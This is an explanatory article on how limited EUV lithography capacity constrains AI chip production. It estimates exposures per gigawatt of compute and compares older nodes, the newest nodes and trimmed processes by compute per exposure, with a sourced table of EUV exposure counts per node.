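# Choosing a chip process to get the most AI compute from limited EUV lithography

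## What an EUV exposure is and why it might be rationed

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) to print the finest patterns on advanced computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines, called scanners. Chipmakers use them to make the processors that train and run AI models, and increasingly the memory chips used with those processors. Newer manufacturing processes usually put each wafer of chips through the scanners more times than older ones did. So if scanner time runs short, or a government limits it, a chipmaker might get more total AI computing power from an older process that uses less scanner time, even though each chip would be slower. The better choice depends on how much computing power each process yields for the scanner time it uses.

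### How a scanner prints a layer

The raw material is a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 300 mm across that will end up as dozens or hundreds of chips. Factories build those chips upward, one patterned layer on top of another. For each pattern they coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light hits it, and load the wafer into a scanner. The scanner is in essence a projector, as ASML's *Lithography principles* explains. It shines light through a mask, a sort of stencil that holds the pattern, shrinks the image and focuses it on the wafer, then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. (EUV masks reflect the light instead of letting it through, because nearly every material absorbs light at 13.5 nm, but the principle is the same.)

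An EUV exposure, or wafer pass, is one pass of a whole wafer through an EUV scanner to print one pattern. The scanner's mirrors are precise only over a narrow arc, according to the reference site *Semiconductor Technology from A to Z*, so it prints each copy of the pattern by moving the mask and wafer together past a slit until the light has covered the full field. That field measures 26 by 33 mm, and the scanner repeats the sweep dozens of times to fill the wafer, as Dylan Patel described in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview of March 2026. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a chip supply chain research firm. All the sweeps in one pass count as a single exposure.

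The factory then develops the resist, etches or deposits material, cleans the wafer and starts again with the next mask. Each new pattern has to land within about 3 nm of the one beneath it. Brainport Eindhoven, the development organisation of ASML's home region, says an entire chip takes 100 or more repetitions. Patel gives a figure of about 70 for a 3 nm wafer, of which about 20 use EUV. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the previous generation of machines, print the other 50 or so coarser patterns.

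### Why shorter light prints finer features

The wavelength of light limits how fine a line it can draw. Engineers estimate the limit with the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature that the scanner can print. In a pattern of evenly spaced lines, it is the width of one line. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The coefficient k1 combines the effects of the rest of the process, such as the resist and how light falls on the mask. The physical lower limit of k1 is 0.25.

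DUV immersion scanners use 193 nm light and a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises their aperture to 1.35. At the limiting k1 of 0.25, their smallest feature is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. Standard EUV scanners have an aperture of only 0.33, so their smallest feature is 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 10 nm. The wavelength is 14 times shorter, but the smaller aperture reduces the improvement in resolution to a factor of about 3.5. In practice, resolution is a little worse than the limit. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists 13 nm, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.32.

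ASML has also begun to sell EUV scanners with a numerical aperture of 0.55, which van Schoot, Lok and colleagues describe in *The High NA EUV exposure tool*. By the same formula, these could reach about 6 nm. The industry calls them High NA and the standard machines low-NA. Low-NA machines still make up nearly all of ASML's EUV output.

Before EUV arrived, chipmakers printed features finer than 36 nm using multipatterning. In one form of it, described by Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es in *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore’s Law*, they split a dense pattern over several masks and sent the wafer through the DUV scanner several times. EUV was attractive because a single exposure could replace several DUV passes and the etching steps between them. For the same reason, a factory short of EUV could in principle move some layers back to DUV.

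### What a node name means

Names such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm are labels for generations of chip manufacturing process, called nodes, rather than measurements. ASML's scanners print layers for all three and resolve 13 nm, so any line they print in one exposure on a "3 nm" chip is much wider than 3 nm. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI processors, introduced N7, N5, N3 and N2 in that order, with variants in between. Its N4, and the 4N version it makes for the chip designer Nvidia, are refinements of N5 and belong to the same family. Transistors generally get denser and more efficient from one node to the next. The number of EUV exposures usually rises too, but it can differ between versions of the same node.

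The same scanner can serve several nodes. ASML lists its NXE:3600D for 5 nm and 3 nm logic (the chips that compute) and for leading-edge DRAM (the working memory), so a factory could use an hour on that machine for any of these. But ASML lists the older NXE:3400C only for 7 nm and 5 nm, which suggests that part of the installed fleet suits the older processes better.

### Two million exposures for a gigawatt

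The load on EUV scanners depends on both the number of wafers and the number of exposures each wafer needs. Most EUV layers take one exposure, but a layer whose pattern is too dense to print in one exposure takes two or more. A scanner's annual capacity is measured in exposures. If it can make 600,000 a year, it can process 30,000 wafers that need 20 exposures each, or 60,000 wafers that need 10.

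Patel used this kind of count to estimate the scanner time needed to make the chips for one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin systems, the generation after Blackwell. By his figures, the chips take about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. At 20 exposures each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million exposures, and Patel put the total for all the wafers at roughly 2 million. He did not break down the remaining 0.9 million, but there are so few 5 nm wafers that nearly all of it must be for DRAM, at about five exposures per wafer. Around two-fifths of the exposures therefore go to memory, and changing the logic process would not affect them.

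To turn exposures into machines, Patel assumed that a scanner handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 exposures a year

2,000,000 / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 scanners

Patel's own round figure is three and a half scanners per gigawatt. This means three and a half scanners working for one year. Scanners last for many years, so they can then make chips for another gigawatt.

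The 75 wafers an hour is the least certain number here. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that its current machines process 230 wafers an hour and that a 260-an-hour model is due in 2027. At 230 an hour and the same uptime, a gigawatt would need only about 1.1 scanners. Scanners normally run slower in production than their rated speed. Each mirror in an EUV scanner reflects only about 70% of the light, so very little reaches the wafer, and layers whose resist needs a bigger dose take longer to print. Many installed machines are also older and slower than the current model. It is unclear whether these reasons explain the full threefold difference.

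AI's share of EUV use gives a rough check on the hourly rate. *The Binding Constraint* (2026), a release from the energy analytics firm Enverus, estimates that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV passes in 2025. Patel put the number of installed scanners at 250 to 300. At 75 wafers an hour, AI's share of that fleet would be enough for 15 to 22 gigawatts a year, close to the 20 gigawatts or so that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. At 230 an hour, the same share would be enough for 45 to 68 gigawatts, which is hard to reconcile with what companies are building. The comparison is weak evidence because it mixes years and chip generations and leaves out data centres in other countries, but it favours a rate nearer to Patel's. His figure of 2 million exposures does not depend on the rate, which is a good reason to count the budget in exposures rather than machines.

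### How many scanners there are to share

In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its low-NA EUV capacity for the year at around 65 machines. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* translates this into 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, 110 new machines would be enough for about 31 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year if AI got all of them, but it won't, because phones and PCs also need EUV.

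The supply of exposures should grow faster than the number of machines. Dassen told analysts that the 2027 machines will be faster models, so they will add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). ASML also sells upgrades that speed up scanners already in the factories. In March Patel expected ASML to reach a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, but by July the company was looking at 110 for 2028.

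Demand has grown faster still. In the July video interview (transcript in ASML, 2026), ASML's executives said they had nearly all the EUV orders they needed for 2027 and a large number for 2028. They said AI was leading customers to add a lot of capacity at 5, 4 and 3 nm, not just at the newest process. In October the chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for both years would not fully meet demand. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) quotes him and reports that some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and even 2030. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that the expected shortfall rests on customers' forecasts, which can still change before the machines arrive. This evidence makes a shortage look likely, but its size is uncertain.

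The supply chain limits scanner production more than money does, according to Patel. By his figures, the three and a half scanners needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could pay far more for scanner time if that brought more of it. The light source makes EUV light by hitting each droplet of tin three times with a laser. The optics come mainly from the German firm Zeiss, where a small, highly specialised workforce makes mirrors that must have almost no defects. ASML and its suppliers cannot train such people quickly, and earlier booms and busts have made them wary of expanding ahead of demand. Floor space seems to matter less, since Fouquet told analysts in July that both 30% increases would fit into ASML's existing buildings.

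### Compute per exposure

A government could create the same scarcity by legally limiting how many EUV scanners may operate or how many exposures they may make. In a shortage, the year's total depends instead on ASML's deliveries and the speed of the installed machines. High prices ease a shortage over time by pushing ASML to expand, while a legal cap changes only if the law does. In either case, the chipmaker has an exposure budget for the year, a fixed number of wafer passes, and must decide which wafers get them.

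If the aim is as much AI computing as possible, the quantity to compare is compute per exposure:

compute per exposure = (good chips per wafer × throughput per chip) / EUV exposures per wafer

Throughput means arithmetic operations per second. A fair comparison uses the same number format for every chip, because a processor can do many more operations per second on 4-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Only working chips count toward throughput, since defective chips use exposures but provide no computation.

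Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older process needs 10 exposures per wafer and a newer one needs 20, and that a wafer from the newer process delivers 1.6 times as much computing. With a budget of one million exposures, the older process can make 100,000 wafers. The newer process can make 50,000, which deliver as much computing as 80,000 of the older wafers. The older process therefore delivers 25% more computing in total. Because the newer process uses twice as many exposures per wafer, it would have to deliver more than twice the computing per wafer to come out ahead. However, the older process has to make twice as many wafers, which requires more of every other machine in the factory, and its chips will probably use more electricity for the same work. Compute per exposure doesn't include these drawbacks or the exposures used to make the memory.

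## Three answers to a shortage of EUV exposures

A chipmaker that runs short of EUV exposures could move its AI chips to an older process that uses fewer of them per wafer. It could instead use all its exposures on the newest process, if the extra compute from each wafer justifies the extra exposures. Or it could modify the newest process so that each wafer needs fewer exposures.

Dylan Patel and his host, Dwarkesh Patel, discussed the case for and against returning to older chip processes in the March 2026 podcast interview that produced the estimate of two million exposures per gigawatt. Dylan Patel had just argued that EUV scanners would become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029 when Dwarkesh Patel asked why chipmakers couldn't simply use their older factories.

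### Step back to an older node

Dwarkesh Patel suggested that if EUV became the bottleneck, companies might get around it by printing 7 nm chips with DUV scanners and multipatterning, as in China. For several years, he said, people had predicted that one bottleneck or another would stop the growth of AI computing, and companies had found ways around it. For example, when the electricity grid could not supply a data centre, they put gas turbines on the site.

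He then compared how fast two Nvidia processors handle 16-bit numbers. The A100, a 7 nm chip, does 312 trillion operations a second. The B100, a Blackwell chip made on an N5-class process, does a little over 1,000 trillion by his figure, or about three times as many. Some of that gain came from better chip design, which Nvidia could repeat in a new 7 nm chip, so he thought the process itself had contributed little.

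Dylan Patel gave a looser figure for Blackwell, 1,000 to 2,000 trillion, and the top of that range is a gain of more than sixfold. But a B100 package holds two large dies (separate pieces of silicon), while an A100 package holds one of similar size, so the gain per die is only about 1.6 to 3 times. Exposures go to whole wafers, so the per-die comparison is the relevant one, and it helps Dwarkesh Patel's case.

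His estimate of the capacity was rougher. He assumed that TSMC made about 150,000 wafers a month at 3 nm and had similar capacity at 7 nm. After discounting the older wafers by 50% for their lower density, he suggested that they might add "another fifty or hundred gigawatts". By June, the 3 nm figure had reached as much as 175,000 wafers a month, according to *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026).

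That looks too high for a single year. At 150,000 wafers a month, the 7 nm lines would make 1.8 million a year. By Dylan Patel's figure, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic. If a 7 nm wafer provides half as much compute as a 3 nm wafer, the lines could match about 16 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year, but only if they made nothing else. Matching fifty gigawatts would take three years, and a hundred would take six. Still, 16 gigawatts is not far short of the 20 or so that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026.

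The strong form of the argument is to return to 7 nm. If DUV scanners print every layer, the logic wafer uses no EUV exposures, so its compute adds to whatever the exposure budget already provides. The mild form is to stay on N5 class instead of moving to 3 nm. N5-class wafers do need EUV and take scanner time that could go to 3 nm wafers, so the older process must provide more compute per exposure to be the better choice. But staying on N5 class is a much smaller retreat than returning to 7 nm. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), found that in March 2026 Nvidia was still on course to ship more Blackwell chips (N5 class) than Rubin chips (3 nm) that year.

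Dylan Patel had himself supplied a good argument for the mild form a few years earlier, though his concern then was money. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, put the price of a wafer on N3E, the relaxed version of TSMC's 3 nm process, at about 35% above N5, partly on the strength of industry rumours. In the best case, N3E fitted 56% more circuitry into the same area. A more typical chip, with half its area in logic and the rest in on-chip memory and analogue circuits, gained only about 30%, largely because the memory cells did not shrink at all. Dividing density by price gives the number of transistors per dollar, relative to N5:

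best case: 1.56 / 1.35 ≈ 1.16

typical chip: 1.30 / 1.35 ≈ 0.96

So at the higher wafer price, the typical chip got no more transistors per dollar, although the transistors were faster and used less power. Designing a chip for the newest process also costs more, so a company has to sell more chips to recover the cost. Patel and Ahmad expected many firms to stay on N5-class processes for a long time, and others to move only the computing part of a product to 3 nm and leave memory and analogue circuits on separate dies made on older processes. Splitting a product this way would also save EUV exposures, since only the circuits that gain from the new process would use its EUV layers.

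Staying on N5 class still brought improvements because TSMC kept refining the family. N4 shrank the chip area by about 6% and needed fewer masks, and N4P used 22% less power than the original N5.

The same reasoning works with exposures in place of dollars, but the newer process may compare less favorably. The original 3 nm process, N3B, had almost twice as many EUV layers as N5 by Patel and Ahmad's count, so exposures per wafer rose faster than density. A chipmaker with a fixed number of exposures would therefore need a large gain in speed to get as much compute from N3B as from N5.

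### Stay at the newest node

The companies that buy AI chips have so far done the opposite. Chiam and colleagues reported that all the main families of AI processor, including those of Nvidia, Google and Amazon, were moving to TSMC's 3 nm processes in 2026. They expected AI to take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. This is good evidence of which process is best at present prices. It is weaker evidence of what chipmakers would do under a cap, because chip designers pay for wafers, not exposures, and in March Dylan Patel said TSMC was not raising prices despite the shortage.

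In his reply to Dwarkesh Patel, he gave reasons for the preference that would still apply under a cap. He first objected to comparing the chips at 16 bits, because the newer ones were designed mainly for smaller number formats. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit arithmetic, but its next generation, Hopper, was mainly for 8-bit numbers, and Rubin is mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit ones. Even at 16 bits, he put Rubin at about 5,000 trillion operations a second, sixteen times the A100's figure, or eight times per die.

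He accepted that a new 7 nm chip could adopt the smaller formats too, but thought it would still fall further behind than the raw arithmetic suggests, because large models run across many chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, split its model across 160 processors to serve its users. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, closer to one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and roughly a tenth of that between racks. Each transfer between chips also takes time and power. A denser process puts more of the computing on each chip, so less data has to move between chips or racks.

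These losses multiply. In the invented example at the end of the last section, the newer process used twice the exposures but delivered only 1.6 times the computing per wafer, so it produced less computing per exposure. Suppose that fewer crossings between chips also let the newer processors do 1.3 times as much useful work per unit of arithmetic. The gain per wafer becomes 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08, and the newer process produces slightly more useful work per exposure. The usual measure of throughput, peak operations per second, doesn't include this extra gain.

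It is harder to say how much of this advantage comes from the node. Dylan Patel's most striking example was that Blackwell served certain models about twenty times better than Hopper at a set speed, but both generations use N5-class processes. The example shows that networking and system design matter a great deal, but not that such gains require a smaller transistor. Patel did argue that some of Rubin's improvements would be impossible on 7 nm even with a new design.

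Dwarkesh Patel then asked whether an older process could make up for weaker dies by packaging more of them together. Packaging joins several dies so closely that they act almost as one chip. Nvidia's B200 joins two dies this way, and its Rubin Ultra will join four.

Dylan Patel answered that it could to some extent, and that Huawei has done so with its Ascend processors. But data slows down a little when it crosses from die to die, even inside a package, and very large packages run into limits on cooling, networking and memory bandwidth. His example was Tesla's Dojo, which put 25 chips in a package the size of a wafer. Dojo had no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that normally sits beside an AI processor, and it suited older image-recognition networks better than the transformers behind today's language models.

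Packaging can probably do as much for 3 nm dies as for 7 nm dies, so it can't close the gap between the nodes. But when EUV exposures are limited, 7 nm chips don't have to match 3 nm chips to be the better choice, if their wafers need few enough exposures.

Dylan Patel thought the older factories were unlikely to be used on a large scale, but said the industry might "go crazy enough" to do it if the extra computing were worth the higher cost and power consumption. His account of the market earlier in the interview makes that easier to imagine. He argued that when buyers can't get enough new chips, the price of an old one depends on the value of the work it can do, not on how it compares with the latest model. He estimated that an H100, a Hopper chip, costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy over five years, yet some AI companies were signing two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour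 for H100s that were already about two years old.

Dwarkesh Patel proposed making 7 nm wafers in addition to the newest ones, but much of the reply was about why they would be a poor substitute. A factory that uses only DUV takes no EUV exposures away from a 3 nm line, so both could run at once. The two compete for exposures only when the older process also needs EUV, as N5-class processes do.

### Keep the node and trim its EUV steps

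TSMC has already removed EUV steps from a node when no cap required it. Its original 3 nm process, N3B, printed some of its densest layers with two EUV exposures each. N3B was expensive, its yields were poor, and few customers besides Apple wanted it. For N3E, TSMC relaxed some dimensions so that one exposure was enough, and the number of EUV exposures fell from 25 to 19 by Patel and Ahmad's figures. At an engineering conference in December 2022, TSMC said that switching three critical layers from double to single patterning reduced complexity and cost and shortened production time.

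With 475 EUV exposures, a fab can make 19 wafers at 25 exposures each or 25 wafers at 19 each. The 19-exposure process therefore makes 32% more wafers and yields more total computing unless each wafer loses at least 24% of its output. N3E appears to have lost much less. Its logic was only slightly less dense than N3B's, at similar speed and power, though its memory cells were as large as N5's. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* reported that N3E was also expected to have better yields, which would mean more good chips from the same exposures.

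*TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* (James) reports that TSMC recovered some of the lost density through changes in circuit design. One technique, FinFlex, lets designers mix small, efficient building blocks with larger, faster ones on the same chip. *TSMC 3nm FinFlex + Self-Aligned Contacts, Intel EMIB 3 + Foveros Direct* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) gives TSMC's figures for it. The densest option took 36% less area than a comparable N5 block and used 30% less power at the same speed. The fastest option ran 32% faster than N5 at the same power but took only 15% less area. These are a manufacturer's claims about small blocks, and whole chips gain less, but they suggest that a process can give up many EUV exposures and still improve on the node before it.

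The drawback of trimming a process is the work and time it takes. Circuit designs for N3B do not carry over to N3E, so chip companies had to redo them. N3E also entered production most of a year after N3B, even though TSMC had been developing it before N3B went on sale. A chipmaker could respond to a sudden cap this way only if it already had a trimmed process nearly ready.

There may be more exposures to cut at 2 nm. Processes of that class could contain more than ten steps with multiple EUV exposures, according to *EUV Requirements Halved?* (Patel, Cozma and Ahmad, 2023), which examines Sculpta, a machine from the large chip equipment maker Applied Materials. A factory with Sculpta prints a looser pattern once instead of multipatterning a dense layer. The machine then fires a ribbon of plasma at the wafer at an angle, which stretches the holes or trenches in one direction and brings their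 ends closer together.

Applied Materials said this machine could halve EUV use on some layers. It can replace a second exposure that only improves the shape of a pattern, but not one that adds features, because it cannot fit more wires or holes into an area than a single exposure prints. Patel and colleagues thought the machine was real and useful but stressed that factories could not use it everywhere.

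High-NA scanners are another way to print in one exposure what now takes two. SemiAnalysis estimates that, for the coming generation of processes, that single exposure would cost considerably more than two on existing machines. A cap on exposures could make the extra cost worthwhile, but not soon, because TSMC plans to introduce High-NA machines into volume production only from 2030 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target puts High NA EUV suppliers*). If the cap were on machines instead, High-NA scanners would count toward it, since they are also EUV scanners.

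The remaining option, on any node, is to give some EUV layers back to DUV and accept the extra passes on those older machines.

### Where the answers disagree

The choice of process depends heavily on how many exposures each one needs. N5 could be a better choice than N3B if it delivered a little more than half as much computing per wafer. If "almost double" means that N5 has about 13 EUV layers, then N3E's 19 raise that threshold to about two-thirds. A difference of six exposures could therefore change which process is better, and the published counts are not very reliable. Some writers say "layers" where they seem to mean exposures, because replacing double patterning with single patterning would not by itself reduce the number of layers. AnandTech also gives 19 for N3E, but it credits the number partly to SemiAnalysis, so the two sources are not fully independent.

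How much of a chip's performance comes from its node is just as open to argument. Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel agree that Nvidia's newer processors are much better than the A100. Dwarkesh attributes most of the gain in 16-bit arithmetic to changes that Nvidia could also make at 7 nm. Dylan thinks that density helps in several ways, most of which don't show up in a count of operations. Separating the effects of design and process requires comparing chips that differ in only one of them, but Nvidia usually changes both.

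The strong form of stepping back also depends on DUV multipatterning working at a tolerable cost and yield, as does any plan to keep a newer node but move some of its layers off EUV. Each additional pass takes time on other machines and adds another chance of misaligning one pattern with the last. China's 7 nm production shows that the approach is possible, but it doesn't show how many good chips come off each wafer or how far the method extends below 7 nm.

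Something other than EUV may run out first. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues found that TSMC was short of cleanroom space, the dust-free floor area where the machines stand, and would be unable to meet demand for 3 nm wafers for two years. This strengthens the case for using existing 7 nm lines, but not for building more N5 capacity, which would take up the same scarce floor space and produce less computing per wafer. Chiam and colleagues also thought the shortage of advanced packaging was easing, but packaging was still tight in September, along with 3 nm and 2 nm capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Older chips would need more packages for the same amount of computing. AI processors at every node also need memory beside them, so if HBM is the scarcest part, extra logic wafers will not produce more working AI systems, however few exposures they use.

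## How many EUV exposures each node needs

Chipmakers seldom publish how many EUV exposures a process needs, so most totals come from analysts and the trade press. Chipmakers more often describe changes, such as TSMC's statement that N3E prints three layers once instead of twice. The totals for the 7 nm and 5 nm processes agree to within one or two exposures. Those from 3 nm onwards are less certain, and much of the detail comes from one firm, SemiAnalysis.

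In 2020, ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, told investors that logic chips had over 10 EUV layers at N5 and would have over 20 at N3. Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* gives more exact numbers for TSMC, with up to four layers on N7+ (a later version of its 7 nm process) and up to 14 on N5. Paul van Gerven, in *EUV needs a couple more years to fully mature*, gives the same two numbers but notes that Wennink did not mention TSMC by name.

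The fullest list of EUV exposures by node is in Silicon Matter's *ASML debunks peak litho narrative* (2024), an investor's blog post that gives no source for the list. TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024) reports counts for Samsung from the Korean outlet TheElec. Nobody seems to have published a count for N3P, the successor to N3E. It probably needs the same number of exposures as N3E, because Shilov's AnandTech report *TSMC* (2024) describes it as an optical shrink, which means TSMC prints almost the same design slightly smaller, under compatible design rules.

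| Process | EUV exposures per wafer | Where the number comes from | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7 | 0 | Silicon Matter lists N7+ as TSMC's first process with EUV | High |
| TSMC N7+ | Up to 4 | Trade press (Tom's Hardware, van Gerven); the blog has 4 to 5 | High |
| TSMC N6 | Up to 5 | Silicon Matter | Medium |
| TSMC N5 | About 14 | Trade press, "up to 14"; ASML, over 10; the blog, 14 to 15 | Fairly high |
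| TSMC N4 | 14 to 16 | Silicon Matter | Medium to low |
| TSMC N3B | About 25 | Analysts (Patel and Ahmad); ASML, over 20 | Medium |
| TSMC N3E | 19 or 20 | Patel and Ahmad, 19; the blog, 19 to 20 | Medium |
| TSMC N3P | Probably as N3E | Inferred from Shilov's description | Medium to low |
| TSMC N2 | 20 or more | Silicon Matter's expectation before production | Low |
| Samsung 3 nm | 20 | TheElec, through TrendForce | Medium |
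| Samsung 2 nm | 26 to 29 | TheElec: "late-20", 30% above 3 nm | Medium to low |
| Samsung 1.4 nm | Over 30 (planned) | TheElec | Low |
| Intel 18A | Unknown | Intel and ASML describe individual layers, not a total | None |

The N4 entry is important because Nvidia makes its Blackwell chips on a process from that family, but confidence in it is low. Silicon Matter reports that N4 uses slightly more EUV than N5, while Patel and Ahmad say that TSMC reduced the number of masks. Both could be right if the masks TSMC dropped were for DUV layers. TSMC says that N4 and N4P are compatible with N5's design rules, so 14 EUV exposures is a reasonable working figure for the N5 class.

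If an N5 wafer needs 13 EUV exposures, it must provide about two-thirds as much compute as an N3E wafer to match N3E's compute per exposure. That share rises to about 74% with 14 exposures and 79% with 15.

### Why the counts rose from N7 to N3B

The number of EUV exposures rose because the lines on a chip moved closer together. The distance between the centres of neighbouring lines is called the pitch. The 36 nm limit of DUV immersion scanners corresponds to a pitch of 72 nm, and the 13 nm rating of standard EUV scanners to a pitch of 26 nm. In 2023, Patel and colleagues put the practical limit for one EUV exposure at a pitch of around 30 to 32 nm, given the resists and alignment of the time.

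A layer with a 40 nm pitch, for example, needs either several DUV passes or one EUV exposure. Below about 30 nm, even EUV usually needs more than one exposure. As TSMC shrank its chips' features, more layers became dense enough to justify EUV, and then the densest became too dense for a single EUV exposure.

N7's tightest metal lines had a pitch of about 40 nm, judging from Patel and Ahmad's comparison with N5. One EUV exposure could have printed them, but the early light sources were too weak. At 7 nm, EUV could not compete on cost with printing a layer in four DUV passes, according to Patel and Koch (2025) in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*. According to Patel (2022) in *Can You Trust Semiconductor Capital Equipment Firms?*, TSMC first tried EUV on a few layers of N7+, a process used for only two chips, one for Huawei and one for mining cryptocurrency.

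At N5, the lowest metal layer has a 28 nm pitch, and another metal layer a little above it has a 35 nm pitch. DUV would have needed many passes for such layers, so TSMC moved about ten more exposures to EUV. Wennink also attributed the rising counts to the large advantage of a single EUV exposure over DUV multipatterning.

Patel and colleagues say that N5 also has one step with EUV multipatterning. They do not identify the step, but it is most likely the lowest metal layer, at 28 nm. If the published figure of 14 is the number of layers, that step would bring the number of exposures to 15.

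N3B used much more EUV multipatterning. Patel and Ahmad list six layers that needed it: the contacts that connect to the transistors, the three lowest metal layers (M0, M1 and M2), and two layers of vias, the vertical links between metal layers. Each second exposure adds dozens of other steps, including etching, cleaning and measurement. Double patterning doesn't fully halve the pitch, because the factory has to leave room for misalignment between the two prints. Patel and colleagues put the smallest practical pitch at about 21 to 23 nm.

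The list of six double-exposed layers fits the published totals. If N3B had 19 EUV layers and six of them took two exposures each, it needed 25 exposures. In that case, only about five of the eleven exposures that TSMC added after N5 came from moving new layers to EUV, and most of the rest were second exposures.

### How N3E cut the count

The fall from 25 exposures to 19 makes sense if all six layers on Patel and Ahmad's list went from two exposures to one when TSMC relaxed their pitches. But TSMC itself mentions only three layers, which would leave 22 exposures. TSMC may have lowered the count further by removing EUV from other layers, since Shilov says N3E dropped some EUV layers altogether.

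The sources also disagree on whether N3E still has any double patterning. Shilov says it avoids EUV double patterning completely. Byrne, in *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node*, says only that it has fewer double-patterned layers than N3B, and James says TSMC went back to single patterning on some layers. Byrne and James are more likely to be right, because N3E's lowest metal layer has a pitch of 23 nm, according to Patel and colleagues. Lines at that pitch are about 11.5 nm wide, finer than the 13 nm that ASML's standard scanners can resolve, so a single exposure is very unlikely to print them.

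Patel and Ahmad had listed that same metal layer among those that went back to one exposure. If it still takes two, their count rises from 19 to 20, the round number that Patel and Patel used for a 3 nm wafer in their podcast interview. The best estimate is 19 or 20, but 22 isn't ruled out. With a million exposures, a factory could make about 52,600 wafers at 19 exposures each, 50,000 at 20, or 45,500 at 22.

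N3E's relaxed pitches made it somewhat less dense, but it seems to have achieved the better yields expected in return. According to Shilov, TSMC had reported by May 2024 that N3E had about as many defects per unit of area as N5 did at the same age.

### N2 and its second metal layer

N2, the next generation, packs transistors at least 15% more densely than N3E, which would normally mean more EUV exposures. TSMC avoided some of them by printing M1, the metal layer just above M0, with one EUV exposure followed by one etch (1P1E). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) reports that this lowered the capacitance of N2's basic circuit blocks by nearly 10%. TSMC says it also led to "a saving of multiple EUV masks".

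Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, call the details a mystery. The missing details include what TSMC compared the new method with. If Patel and Ahmad are right, N3E already printed M1 with one exposure, so N2 could not have saved exposures on that layer relative to N3E. TSMC more likely compared the method with N3B, or with a multi-exposure method it considered for N2. Either way, the saving is real, but it doesn't show that N2 needs fewer exposures overall than N3E.

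There is little evidence on how many EUV exposures N2 needs in total. Silicon Matter expected 20 or more. If N2 had N3E's 19 EUV layers and the ten or so multipatterned steps that Patel and colleagues thought possible for its generation, it would need about 29 exposures, the top of the range that TheElec reports for Samsung's 2 nm process. N2 therefore plausibly needs between 20 and the high 20s. At 20, an N2 wafer would use about as many exposures as an N3E wafer. At 28, it would have to provide about 40% to 50% more compute than an N3E wafer to match N3E's compute per exposure.

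### Replacing a second exposure with plasma

Sculpta, Applied Materials' pattern-shaping tool, can narrow the gap between the ends of two wires. Printing the wires and the gap in one exposure becomes unreliable when the gap is too small. Patel and colleagues describe ASML tests in which defects rose exponentially once the gap shrank below 27 nm. They expected the limit to be 30 nm or more for the complex wiring on real chips. The usual solution is to print the wires as continuous lines and cut them with a second exposure.

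Sculpta can replace that cut: the factory prints the wires with a wider gap, and Sculpta then lengthens them to narrow it. Applied Materials says the plasma beam can stretch a feature 20 times as much in the chosen direction as in the other, so the wires get longer without getting much wider. Sculpta can also enlarge vias that would otherwise need two exposures to sit so close together, and remove stray material that bridges two features. The company says this removal cuts bridge defects by more than 90%.

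The company, which sells the tool, estimated that each EUV exposure the tool replaced, and its associated processing, would save about $50 per wafer and $250 million of equipment for a factory that makes 100,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues reached different figures. They expected the first customer to use the tool on the metal layers of a process due in late 2024 or 2025. By 2025, Patel and Koch found that pattern shaping was gaining adoption and that Tokyo Electron had a rival tool, Acrevia. It is still unclear how many exposures per wafer the technique saves on any process in production, so the table does not account for it.

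### One High-NA exposure for three ordinary ones

High-NA scanners can save more than one exposure on a layer. At a lithography conference in 2025, Intel compared two ways of making a dense metal layer for 14A, the process it plans to introduce after 18A. With standard scanners, the layer took three EUV exposures and more than 40 process steps. One exposure printed lines that the factory then split into a finer pattern through deposition and etching. The other two trimmed those lines and added the wider wires. A High-NA scanner printed the whole layer in one exposure and needed far fewer steps.

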